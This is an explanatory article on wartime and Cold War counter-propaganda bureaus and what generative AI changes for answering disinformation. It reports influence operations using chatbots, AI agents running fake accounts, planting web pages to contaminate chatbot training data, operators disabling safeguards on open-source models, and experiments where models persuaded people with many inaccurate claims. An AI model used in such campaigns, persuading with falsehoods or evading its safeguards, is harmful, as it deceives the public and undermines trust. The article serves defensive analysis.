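# Lessons from historical counter-propaganda bureaus for defending against AI disinformation

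## Counter-propaganda bureaus: what they were and how they worked

A counter-propaganda bureau is an office, run by a state or private citizens, that collects false or hostile claims and answers them, tries to suppress them, or exposes the people behind them. Britain and the United States set up several during the Second World War, when officials feared that enemy radio and loose talk at home would wear down civilian morale. Others followed in the Cold War, during the unrest in American cities in the 1960s, and after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. In September and October 2026, Britain, Poland and Austria announced new ones. Most of the older bureaus left better records of what they heard and sent out than of what they achieved.

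### Rumour, disinformation and propaganda

On 30 May 1940 Sidney House, a clerk at the labour exchange in Mansfield, England, told the police that he had heard Lord Haw-Haw threaten that the Germans would occupy the local schools. Lord Haw-Haw was the British press's name for William Joyce, who broadcast in English from Germany. The BBC Monitoring Service, which transcribed foreign radio, checked its transcripts and found no such threat. House then admitted that he had overheard passers-by talking about it, and had added Haw-Haw's name because the story "would have had more effect" that way. *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw*, a history of the Anti-Lies Bureau in Britain's wartime Ministry of Information, opens with the case.

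The talk outside House's garden was a rumour, an unverified claim that passes from person to person. Rumours can be wholly or partly true. In June 1940 the Ministry picked up a story that Haw-Haw had said in a broadcast that the Darlington town hall clock was two minutes slow. The clock was two minutes slow, but no such broadcast had been made.

Misinformation is false or misleading material, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it, so the passers-by in Mansfield were spreading it even if they believed every word. Disinformation requires an intention to deceive. House's claim to have heard the broadcast himself is a minor example, even though he pleaded that he meant no harm, because the definition doesn't require malice. Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* (2020) defines the terms in much the same way and adds that both kinds of falsehood can contribute to a rumour.

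Propaganda is communication meant to win the public over to the sender's cause or weaken their attachment to another, and it can be accurate. Joyce's actual broadcasts dwelt on slum housing, unemployment and class, and the BBC's director general thought their material came "quite fairly accurately from British sources". The BBC estimated in March 1940 that the German stations had 6 million regular listeners in Britain. Counter-propaganda is meant to reduce the effect of such material. Because it also tries to influence the public, people argue about who should be allowed to do it.

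### The sequence of operations

Counter-propaganda involves collecting claims, selecting the ones that need an answer, replying to them, exposing their source and preparing the audience for the next claim. Few organizations have done all of this.

The Anti-Lies Bureau, which the Ministry formed in early 1940, spent most of its time collecting rumours, which appeals in the press asked the public to send in. Staff logged the letters, which let them see where a story turned up and how long it lasted, and compared the stories with BBC transcripts of German broadcasts to learn what the Germans had actually said. Choosing which stories to answer was harder, because officials worried that extra coverage on the BBC would suggest that "the Germans are getting under our skin". The Bureau told other departments that what it passed to the media did not consist of "direct denials of idiotic statements".

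A reply may be private, or it may be a rebuttal (also called a debunk), which is a published answer to a specific false claim. The Bureau at first wrote a personal letter to each informant with whatever correct information it had, but stopped when too many letters arrived.

Exposure means publishing who made or ordered a piece of disinformation, along with the evidence, which shifts attention from the claim to its author. It depends on first establishing who was responsible, which is called attribution. Exposure was the main work of the Active Measures Working Group, which brought together several US agencies under President Reagan. *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017) reports that before any public complaint, the group made sure it could show probable cause that a story was disinformation and that the Soviets were behind it.

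Preparing the audience, now called prebunking, means warning people about a particular falsehood or manipulation technique before they encounter it.

Bureaus have departed from this approach in two ways. One is suppression, which aims to stop people from saying or hearing something. The British authorities prosecuted House under a wartime regulation against false statements, and members of the public wrote to demand that the government jam the German stations. The other is covert propaganda, which hides its sponsor. Britain's Information Research Department studied Soviet tactics and then circulated material covertly through embassies, political parties, journalists and the BBC. Cull and colleagues stress that much of this material was factual; the deception lay in concealing its source. The line between open and covert work can be faint. The Anti-Lies Bureau's overseas publication, *Talking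 Points*, went to "chosen people abroad" whom the Ministry relied on to pass the contents along.

### The main bodies

| Body | Started | Run by | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Lies Bureau | 1940 | British Ministry of Information | Logging and answering rumours, above all those credited to German radio |
| Boston Rumor Clinic | 1942 | Harvard psychologists with a Boston newspaper | Printing readers' rumours each Sunday with a rebuttal |
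| Office of War Information | 1942 | US federal government | War information and propaganda at home and abroad |
| Information Research Department | 1948 | British Foreign Office | Research on Soviet propaganda, circulated covertly |
| Rumour control centres | From 1967 | US cities and civic groups | Answering telephone enquiries about rumours during unrest |
| Active Measures Working Group | 1981 | State Department, CIA, FBI and other US agencies | Exposing Soviet forgeries and planted stories |
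| East StratCom Task Force | 2015 | The EU's diplomatic service | Collecting and rebutting pro-Kremlin disinformation |
| New national centres | Announced September and October 2026 | Britain, Poland, Austria | Countering disinformation, mainly from abroad |

The newest centres are at different stages. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence on 22 September 2026 "to detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). Two months later its remit was still undefined, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). Austria is planning a centre based on a Finnish model, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

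Poland has gone furthest. Its prime minister signed the order creating a centre on 29 September, and Nauka w Polsce's *Gawkowski* (2026) says the centre will issue statements on disinformation it has identified, run a website about the most widespread narratives, and advise the rest of the administration. Warsaw Business Journal's *Counter-Disinformation Center to help secure 2027 elections* (2026) adds that it will coordinate monitoring for those elections. Apart from the website, nearly all of these tasks would have been familiar to the Ministry of Information.

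France created an agency called Viginum in 2021. Its deputy head told Martin's outlet that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception, and does not decide whether individual claims are true. Unlike the wartime offices, which began by checking whether a claim was false, Viginum begins by investigating who runs the accounts.

### Why rumours arise

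The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied American rumours during the war, reduced the matter to a formula:

R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it, and ~ means "varies with". Suppose people in a coastal town are talking about an invasion, and that on scales from 0 to 1 its importance is 0.8 and the ambiguity is 0.5. The product is 0.4. If a clear official bulletin halves the ambiguity to 0.25, the product falls to 0.2. Because the factors are multiplied, the rumour ends if either drops to zero, however high the other is. If Allport and Postman had added them instead, the formula would predict that a vital subject would go on generating rumour even after everybody knew the facts. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has a scale that measures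 importance or ambiguity this way.

A bureau can do little about importance. No ministry could have persuaded people in the summer of 1940 that invasion did not matter. A bureau can do more about ambiguity. *World War II Rumor Clinics Helped America Battle Wild Gossip* explains that, for Allport and Postman, ambiguity arose not only when news was missing but also when people distrusted the news or refused to accept the facts in it. A bulletin therefore reduces ambiguity only if people believe it.

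The formula has lasted a long time but drawn a good deal of criticism. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote in the encyclopedia article *Rumor* that its exact relationship "has never been demonstrated", but granted that it included the important variables. Allport and Postman adapted the formula from earlier work on how people make predictions. Later researchers found importance hard to measure.

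The formula also leaves out emotion. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, planted rumours in four groups of eight people, each group scoring either high or low on a test of anxiety, and the anxious groups passed the rumours on more often. The sample was small, but the groups rated the topics about equally important, so importance cannot easily account for the difference. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later proposed a revised theory that included anxiety as well as uncertainty. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* also links rumours to a sense of threat, whether to life, as after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, or to a job.

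Anxiety does not explain everything either. *How Idle Is Idle Talk* (2007) warns against tying a rumour's meaning to local strains, because the same story turns up in many places with the details adapted to each audience. After Darlington, the slow clock story appeared in Cambridge, Wolverhampton and the Silvertown district of London, then at Ascot racecourse in 1941 and in Harrogate in 1942, so local worries in Darlington cannot fully explain it. Researchers still draw on the formula, however. In *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Spiro and Starbird include two of its elements, uncertainty and significance, among the conditions for judging how far a rumour may spread online.

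Shibutani thought that people who lack reliable news use rumour to pool what they know and work out an explanation together. He called the result "improvised news", which appears when the demand for news exceeds what official channels supply. His view differs from the one suggested by Allport and Postman's earlier experiments, in which one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. The descriptions grew shorter and less accurate, which made rumour look like a message that decays.

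On this view, rumours need not become less accurate as they spread. Shibutani cited a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific whose reports often became more accurate as they spread, because the men checked them and stopped listening to unreliable informants. When people are intensely excited, as in a catastrophe, they relax those checks and act on stories they would otherwise question. A week after the floods of 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled the town because of a rumour that a dam was about to break.

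Events in Britain fit the idea of unmet demand. When people learned in July 1940 that the government had withheld news of the troopship Lancastria's sinking, more of them tuned in to the German station at Hamburg "to obtain a more correct version", according to one official report. The Ministry's head of Home Intelligence, Mary Adams, advised that the best way to fight Haw-Haw was to improve BBC reception and the official bulletins.

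Shibutani concluded that denials usually fail, because rumours don't grow unless people find them plausible, and that censorship and threats of prosecution only increase the appetite for unofficial news. The one method that seemed to work was to convince the public that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine, so that people would dismiss any inconvenient story as its work. He offered no test of this, and the British case counts against it. The British public knew that Haw-Haw worked for the Germans, yet Home Intelligence found in May 1940 that people believed rumours "far more readily" when they were attributed to him. The method would also teach people to dismiss inconvenient stories that are true.

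### How to judge a bureau

The most obvious standard for judging a bureau is whether people who see its reply believe the false claim less than they otherwise would. Testing this requires a comparison with similar people who did not see the reply, which the Anti-Lies Bureau's logbooks of letters cannot provide. Research has not settled whether rebuttals work. Behavioral Scientist reports that they succeeded in some studies and had small, short-lived effects in others. It also reports warnings of a backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the falsehood more than before.

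Reducing the spread of a claim is different from reducing belief in it, since people may repeat a story they doubt or keep quiet about one they believe. Rumour counts are an unreliable measure of spread. Letters to the Anti-Lies Bureau peaked in the crises of 1940 and 1942, so a drop afterwards may show only that the crisis had passed. The amount of campaign activity is an even less reliable measure. In June 1940 the *Daily Mirror* claimed 50,000 pledges from readers never to listen to Haw-Haw again, while a Home Intelligence report blamed the newspaper's campaign for an increase in his audience.

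A bureau can also penalize the source of disinformation, which may be worth doing even if no reader changes their mind. The United States used the threat of sanctions to help stop the Soviet Union from spreading the story that the CIA had created the AIDS virus. Exposure alone can hurt a government that wants a reputation for honesty. Cull and colleagues doubt that exposure hurts present-day Russia much, because Russia does not try to look truthful.

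A bureau can also be judged by whether people trust it and the government behind it. If distrust is a source of ambiguity, as Allport and Postman held, a bureau that people stop believing makes the next rumour easier to spread. This standard often conflicts with the others. An unattributed article may persuade readers because they do not know who supplied it, and then make them trust the government less once they find out. Viginum tries to protect trust by refusing to rule on whether claims are true, although this means giving up part of the job. Its deputy head was wary of inviting comparisons with George Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

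## What generative AI changes for those who answer falsehoods

The Anti-Lies Bureau could follow the story of Darlington's slow clock from letter to letter because the story stayed recognizably the same. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, makes it easy to rewrite such a story for every town, language or reader. It can also run the accounts that spread it. Researchers have measured some of these changes well, especially how much a conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions. They know much less about how many people AI-made falsehoods reach and convince outside experiments.

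### Volume and language

Writing a plausible article in a foreign language used to take a skilled person hours. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, drafts or translates one in seconds, so a small office can publish under many names. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce articles in bulk. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a tenfold rise in AI-generated fake news sites, to more than 1,200 by 2024. That count is two years old and doesn't measure how many people read the sites.

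OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* provides better evidence of what operators do with the technology. The company published it on 8 October 2026 after banning the ChatGPT accounts behind an Iranian and a Russian campaign. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. Roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

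That is fewer than seven articles a month, which one diligent propagandist could have written without help. The operators mainly gained better English, since they used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the language "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. He added that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. The same operators also used ChatGPT to produce social media comments in volume, in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies.

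The Russian operators who targeted Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors on how well the campaign was going. They also used it to translate and edit materials, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). They ran a fake research organization whose local employees wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. A smaller part of the work was forgery, including fake leaked documents. Antoniuk reports that some of the invented stories spread far enough for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them publicly.

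The trick that spread furthest needed little more than an email. By their own account, the operators posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

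OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on a single platform, to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian campaign received a 5, the highest rating OpenAI has yet given, while the Iranian articles received a 4 and the comments a 2. OpenAI also warned that the Russians had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

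### Conversation and tailoring

Wartime broadcasts gave every listener the same words, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections, and its operator can also give it facts about that person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested these two effects separately in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

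Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than reading a 200-word message the model had written. This implies a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. Giving the model a participant's existing views, and in some versions their age, gender and party, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

An instruction to give many facts and much evidence worked best, raising the average shift from 8.34 points to 10.60. It also made the models less accurate: for one version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors look like a by-product of saying more, because a model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information. An operator doesn't need an expensive model either. With extra training in picking persuasive replies,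 a small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 points to 9, level with GPT-4o or slightly ahead.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people with proven skill at persuasion. The strongest were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, they shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more.

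The models' advantage came from speed. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. People were bad at noticing errors. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05, which is close to zero.

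When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing British policy, and the experiments do not show how many people would come to believe in an invented event. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such long conversations outside a survey. Still, the figure of 37 claims ought to worry anyone who writes rebuttals. A reply to one claim leaves 36 unanswered, some true and some false, and nobody outside the conversation knows what they were.

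Companies are still investing in personal profiles. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that appears to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a Lawfare podcast, its system collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles. If the British results hold elsewhere, such profiles may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for tailoring messages.

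### Synthetic voices, video and news logos

Generative AI lets propagandists add a presenter to a news outlet's copied logo, and a voice to read the script in whatever language they want. Viewers then see and hear several familiar but false signs of a news bulletin. Copying the logo takes no AI. Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for cloning the websites of real newspapers, was doing it before ChatGPT existed, and Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) still gives the operation its own chapter.

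The audiences on record are modest. OpenAI counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos from Newstop Africa, an outlet with an AI newsreader, or roughly 5,100 per video. The outlet's TikTok videos drew between 87 and 63,300 views each. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone re-shared the YouTube videos or that news media cited them. View counts don't show whether viewers found a synthetic presenter more convincing than plain text.

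Operators also spread the work across several tools, so each developer may see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for videos, apparently for use in other models. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their fakes circulated online.

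### Agents that run many accounts

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can operate software and complete tasks on its own. It can open a social media account, post from it and answer replies. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals but vary what they write. They adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

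Variation between accounts matters most to investigators, who usually find coordinated accounts because they behave too much alike to be independent. Agents that each have their own slang, photographs and posting hours would leave fewer such matches, making detection harder for an agency such as Viginum, which starts by examining accounts rather than claims. However, Schroeder and colleagues presented much of this as a projection and measured none of it themselves.

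*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents for every stage of a campaign, from opening fake accounts to coordinating the messages. US officials and security researchers called the results crude. A longer reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), quotes a US security official on IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose agents allegedly created thousands of accounts to comment on Israel's national elections. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

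The Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans and gathered nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's figures for what appears to be the same network make it look less like a swarm. According to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand. The follower count also doesn't show how many of the followers were real or read the posts.

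Commercial developers can refuse to help with influence operations. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the agents in the September report ran on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards. No company can shut down a model running on someone else's hardware. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen users switch to open-source models once its restrictions became too much trouble.

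### Websites written for chatbots

Propagandists can also target the chatbots that people consult. A planted article may reach a chatbot's answers if the developer collects it with other web text to train the next model, or if the chatbot finds it in a live search while composing a reply.

Schroeder and colleagues use the term "LLM grooming" for the deliberate contamination of the data used to train large language models (LLMs). Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, so the researchers infer that the network is really meant for the software that gathers text for AI developers. This inference is sensible, but it doesn't show how often chatbots repeat the articles. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that language models using live search occasionally link directly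 to websites that verifiably belong to a foreign operation, but this doesn't establish a rate either.

Even if chatbots rarely repeated planted falsehoods, a bureau would have difficulty tracking the cases, because each falsehood arrives in a private reply, from a source the person chose to ask, and leaves no public post to log. The risk is probably greatest on subjects with little reliable text, where planted pages have less competition. Rumors, which Shibutani called "improvised news", also arise where reliable information is scarce.

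### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that software can produce a convincing recording of anyone, a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. The politician doesn't need to use AI to do this. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users may also try to discredit one another with accusations of being bots, and that some propagandists may even welcome exposure because it leaves everybody less sure of what is real.

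These warnings are based more on argument than on measurement, though one recent case fits them. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that "Russian bots" associated with Germany's AfD party, the MAGA movement in the United States and Reform UK had fallen silent. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, from the social network analysis firm Graphika, found no notable decline in activity. This doesn't prove that every account was genuine, but anyone who believed the posts had a new reason to treat political opponents as bots.

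A bureau that works by refuting false claims can do little when a disputed recording is genuine. It would have to vouch for the recording, and people would have to take its word for it.

### How much harm follows

Sceptics point out that producing more disinformation does not by itself attract more attention to it. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite these findings but reply that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which is a fair point but hard to test.

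Several recent campaigns fit the sceptical view. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that joined American arguments about AI. CyberScoop reports that the campaigns scored only 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, and quotes Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, describing one as "jumping onto the bandwagon" of an existing American debate. OpenAI also found that a Russian operation had reached relatively small audiences despite its elaborate front, a website with copied academic work and an index flattering to Russia.

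Demand for falsehoods also matters. Sidney House needed only gossip and a famous name. The Peruvian school event shows how little this has changed, because the fake email exploited a decades-old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

The newest evidence partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This counts against the fear of a flood of comments and suggests that AI is most useful for getting an article past an editor, as the Iranians used it. The persuasion experiments show that chatbots can change minds, but Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, because messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade. A lasting shift of 1.9 points could matter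 in a close vote if a great many people had such conversations with chatbots.

These verdicts also rest on a skewed sample, because they come largely from campaigns that companies caught, in OpenAI's case because the operators used its product. Linvill said that the Russians' shortcut had helped to get them caught. A campaign that runs on private hardware leaves no such trail, and counts of likes and shares don't include private conversations. So the sceptics have a strong case about mass posting and a weaker one about planted articles, but there is very little evidence either way about private persuasion.

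### What a bureau now has to cope with

A bureau should expect more items than its staff can read, most of which will never reach an audience. Ordinary letters were enough to overwhelm the Anti-Lies Bureau, and its successors have to find the few items that are spreading before they spend time checking whether they are false.

Those who answer falsehoods will also meet the same claim in many wordings and languages at once. A log that matches stories by their phrasing would record one falsehood as hundreds, and people who saw one version may not recognize that a rebuttal quoting another applies to it.

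Some claims will reach people privately, in a chatbot's answer or a long exchange of messages. In 1940 the BBC could transcribe the German broadcasts because they were public. A bureau has no comparable way to monitor private conversations, and few democracies would want it to have one.

Finally, a bureau today will work among people who doubt genuine recordings. The BBC's transcripts could settle what Lord Haw-Haw had said only as long as people accepted them as accurate. A bureau that presents a genuine recording now may have to prove its authenticity before anyone will discuss what is on it.

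## Finding out what people are being told

The Anti-Lies Bureau could read BBC transcripts of the German broadcasts. But the talk they supposedly started took place in shops, factories and kitchens, and officials learned of it only if somebody reported it. Later bureaus have tried telephone lines, secret informants and chatbots, but they still depend on people choosing to report what they hear.

### Letters and transcripts

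Six regular or semi-regular German stations broadcast to Britain in English during the war, with up to nine transmissions a day, each around 15 minutes long. According to *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw*, the department that handled propaganda to enemy countries used the BBC's transcripts to brief the War Cabinet on the main themes and possible ways to counter them.

Bureau staff handled the public's letters separately. They logged each story, along with any action officials had taken, and shared what they learned with other departments. Some of it came up in War Cabinet discussions. Staff also wrote back to ask informants for the name and address of a first-hand witness, and for the date, time and wavelength of the broadcast. The time and wavelength would have led them to the right page of the transcripts.

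The Bureau kept no count of the letters it received, and the hundreds that survive are probably only a sample. In May 1942, during the German raids on historic cities, so many arrived that the Bureau asked other departments for help.

Most writers wanted something in return. They believed the government knew where the next raids would fall, and they asked about their own street, town or workplace. Families who had heard that German stations were naming prisoners of war asked to see the transcripts. McSymonds' Stores, a Liverpool ships' supplier, complained of a rumour that bombs had razed its premises. The store had been damaged but was still trading, and the postal censors would not let it tell its customers. The letters were therefore a better guide to what worried people enough to write than to what most people believed.

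### What Haw-Haw never said

The most widespread story in the Bureau's files was about the town hall clock. It was powerful because it implied that a German spy must be living nearby for Haw-Haw to know that a clock in Darlington was two minutes slow.

The clock really was slow, so anyone who checked only the clock would have had more reason to believe the rest of the story. Only the transcripts could show that Haw-Haw had never mentioned it. The *Daily Mirror* also helped the story in June 1940, when its anti-Haw-Haw column mentioned versions from three other places.

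Stories about bombing worried officials more. People all over the country claimed that Haw-Haw had threatened their district or factory, and some stayed away from work as a result. The transcripts contained nothing so specific. Haw-Haw had said, for example, that bombing Crewe, Rugby and three other towns would be enough to paralyse the railways. Employers asked the Bureau for transcripts to show their workers.

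The transcripts could prove that Haw-Haw had not said something, but not who had started the story. The logbooks were little help either. Stories appeared in both towns and villages and spread in no pattern, and the Bureau struggled to trace them. Some listeners wanted to check the official record themselves, and more of them asked for copies after a BBC programme in February 1940 revealed that the corporation was transcribing the German stations.

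Without the transcripts, however, the Bureau would have wrongly concluded from a count of the letters naming Haw-Haw that Germany was threatening individual British factories by name and watching town clocks.

### How many rumours came from the enemy

American officials reached a similar conclusion. The Office of War Information's *Rumours in Wartime* (1943) analysed 4,500 rumours collected over 11 months and compared them with enemy propaganda since Pearl Harbor. It found "a relatively low relation between the two". Few Americans listened to Axis shortwave radio, and most rumours were hostile to groups other than the enemy, such as Jews, Black Americans, trade unions, the English or the local draft board. Britain's Home Intelligence Division, which circulated the paper in secret, thought its findings matched British experience almost completely.

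The paper gives no figure for the overlap between rumours and enemy broadcasts, and does not explain how the analysts decided that the two matched. A match would not have shown which came first, because enemy broadcasters also picked up rumours that Americans had started. A rumour that matched no broadcast could still have come from enemy agents spreading stories by word of mouth. The Office of War Information had "little doubt" that such agents were at work, but offered no evidence of how much they achieved.

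Still, two governments that had reason to blame the enemy found from the evidence that most of the talk had started at home. The American office also worried that exaggerating the enemy's part might convince people that Axis propaganda was too clever to beat, or lead them to listen to it because they assumed everyone else did. It advised saying that a rumour helped the enemy, which could be true whoever had invented it. It also warned editors against printing hate rumours on their own, even to deny them.

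Bureaus can make the same mistake now. Much like Haw-Haw's supposed listeners, the people who took their political opponents for Russian bots after the Yandex strikes credited a famous foreign source with talk that may have been local. A centre set up to counter hostile states has an added incentive to find one behind each story, since a domestic rumour may fall outside its remit. Before it blames a foreign government, it needs a separate record, like the BBC transcripts, of what that government's outlets and accounts have put out.

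### Telephone lines during the riots

American cities set up telephone services to control rumours after the riots of 1967. The worst riot was in Detroit, where 43 people died. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to investigate the riots, found that rumours had significantly aggravated more than 65 per cent of the disorders it studied. It praised Rumor Central, a telephone service run by Chicago's Commission on Human Relations. By 1975 at least 97 cities had tried some kind of rumour control centre, according to *Det(riot)ers* (Pimentel, 2020), a history thesis on Detroit's version.

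*Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969) describes how the Chicago centre handled calls. When someone rang about nearby smoke and sirens, for example, the operator checked a blackboard and a wall map on which clerks marked confirmed fires, sniping and closed streets. If the fire was on the map, the operator told the caller about it. Otherwise the operator passed a written query to a researcher, who contacted the police at least every 20 minutes. Another staff member listened to incoming reports at police headquarters, and others went to the scene.

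When staff had no information about a block, they looked it up in a directory arranged by address and telephoned residents at random to ask whether they had noticed any trouble. Once they had an answer, they rang the caller back. Clerks typed up new facts and gave them to every operator within two or three minutes.

The assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968 strained this arrangement. Chicago went from two phone lines to five and then to ten, and some callers waited for hours. Time's *Rampage & Restraint* put the total at 40,000 calls in five days, or 8,000 a day. Even if all ten lines had been busy around the clock, calls could have averaged at most 1.8 minutes (10 lines × 1,440 minutes ÷ 8,000 calls). Either the answers were very short or the total includes people who never got through.

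Detroit's centre opened on 11 March 1968, while a strike had shut the city's two main newspapers. Its staff sorted calls into six types: crank calls, gossip, irrelevant questions, questions about particular organizations, speculation about future trouble, and rumours about past or present events. They investigated whatever they could. They read callers with vague predictions a statement that riots were not inevitable and that repeating such rumours did no good. Pimentel reconstructed the number of calls from the surviving logs.

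| Period | Calls logged in Detroit |
|---|---|
| First five days, March 1968 | 1,393 in total, of which police took 813 |
| 22 March to 3 April 1968 | 42.5 a day |
| 4 to 7 April 1968, after King's assassination | 4,294 in total, with a peak of 1,399 on 7 April |
| Second half of April 1968 | 21.2 a day |
| May to July 1968 | 16.8 a day |
| August to December 1968 | 1.3 a day |
| 1969 | 2.2 a day |
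| About 1974 | 3 to 5 a week |

City officials had hoped to use rumours to predict where the next riot would start, but the logs were little help. On 19 March 1968 the centre received 52 calls. The next day, when protesters entered Hudson's, a large department store, the centre received 365. Calls rose after trouble had begun, because people wanted to know what was happening. In quiet periods a larger share of callers offered predictions, which were mostly useless. One woman had heard that a riot would start on 1 July. Her source was a neighbour, who had heard it from an aunt, who had heard it from a woman in Birmingham, Michigan, whose own neighbour had heard it from her cleaner.

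The centres were more useful for giving people facts during a crisis. A caller on 5 April asked whether Detroit was rioting and learned that it was not. It is unclear whether such answers prevented violence. Detroit had no riot after King's death, and officials credited the centre. Yet Chicago, which had the model centre, suffered 11 deaths and 911 injuries in the same period. Time magazine suggested that the toll might have been far higher without Rumor Central, but this cannot be checked. A 1970 survey of 45 cities, requested by an agency of the Justice Department, did not measure the centres' effectiveness, though its author "intuitively concluded" that they were probably worthwhile.

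### Who called and who did not

The people nearest the trouble rarely called. In Detroit, 33 of the surviving reports name the caller, and 25 of those callers were women. All the women whose addresses are given lived in overwhelmingly white suburbs. This sample is tiny, but the centre's director, Richard Marks, also told other cities that most calls came from the white suburbs. Many callers had heard that Black militants were planning to kill white children.

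Seattle's logs are similar. KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* reproduces entries in which callers ask whether it is safe to drive through the mainly Black Central District, or just report seeing a group of Black people. Time reported that a supposed gang of young Black men, described in a tip as waiting on a corner with clubs, turned out to be a junior baseball team waiting for a bus.

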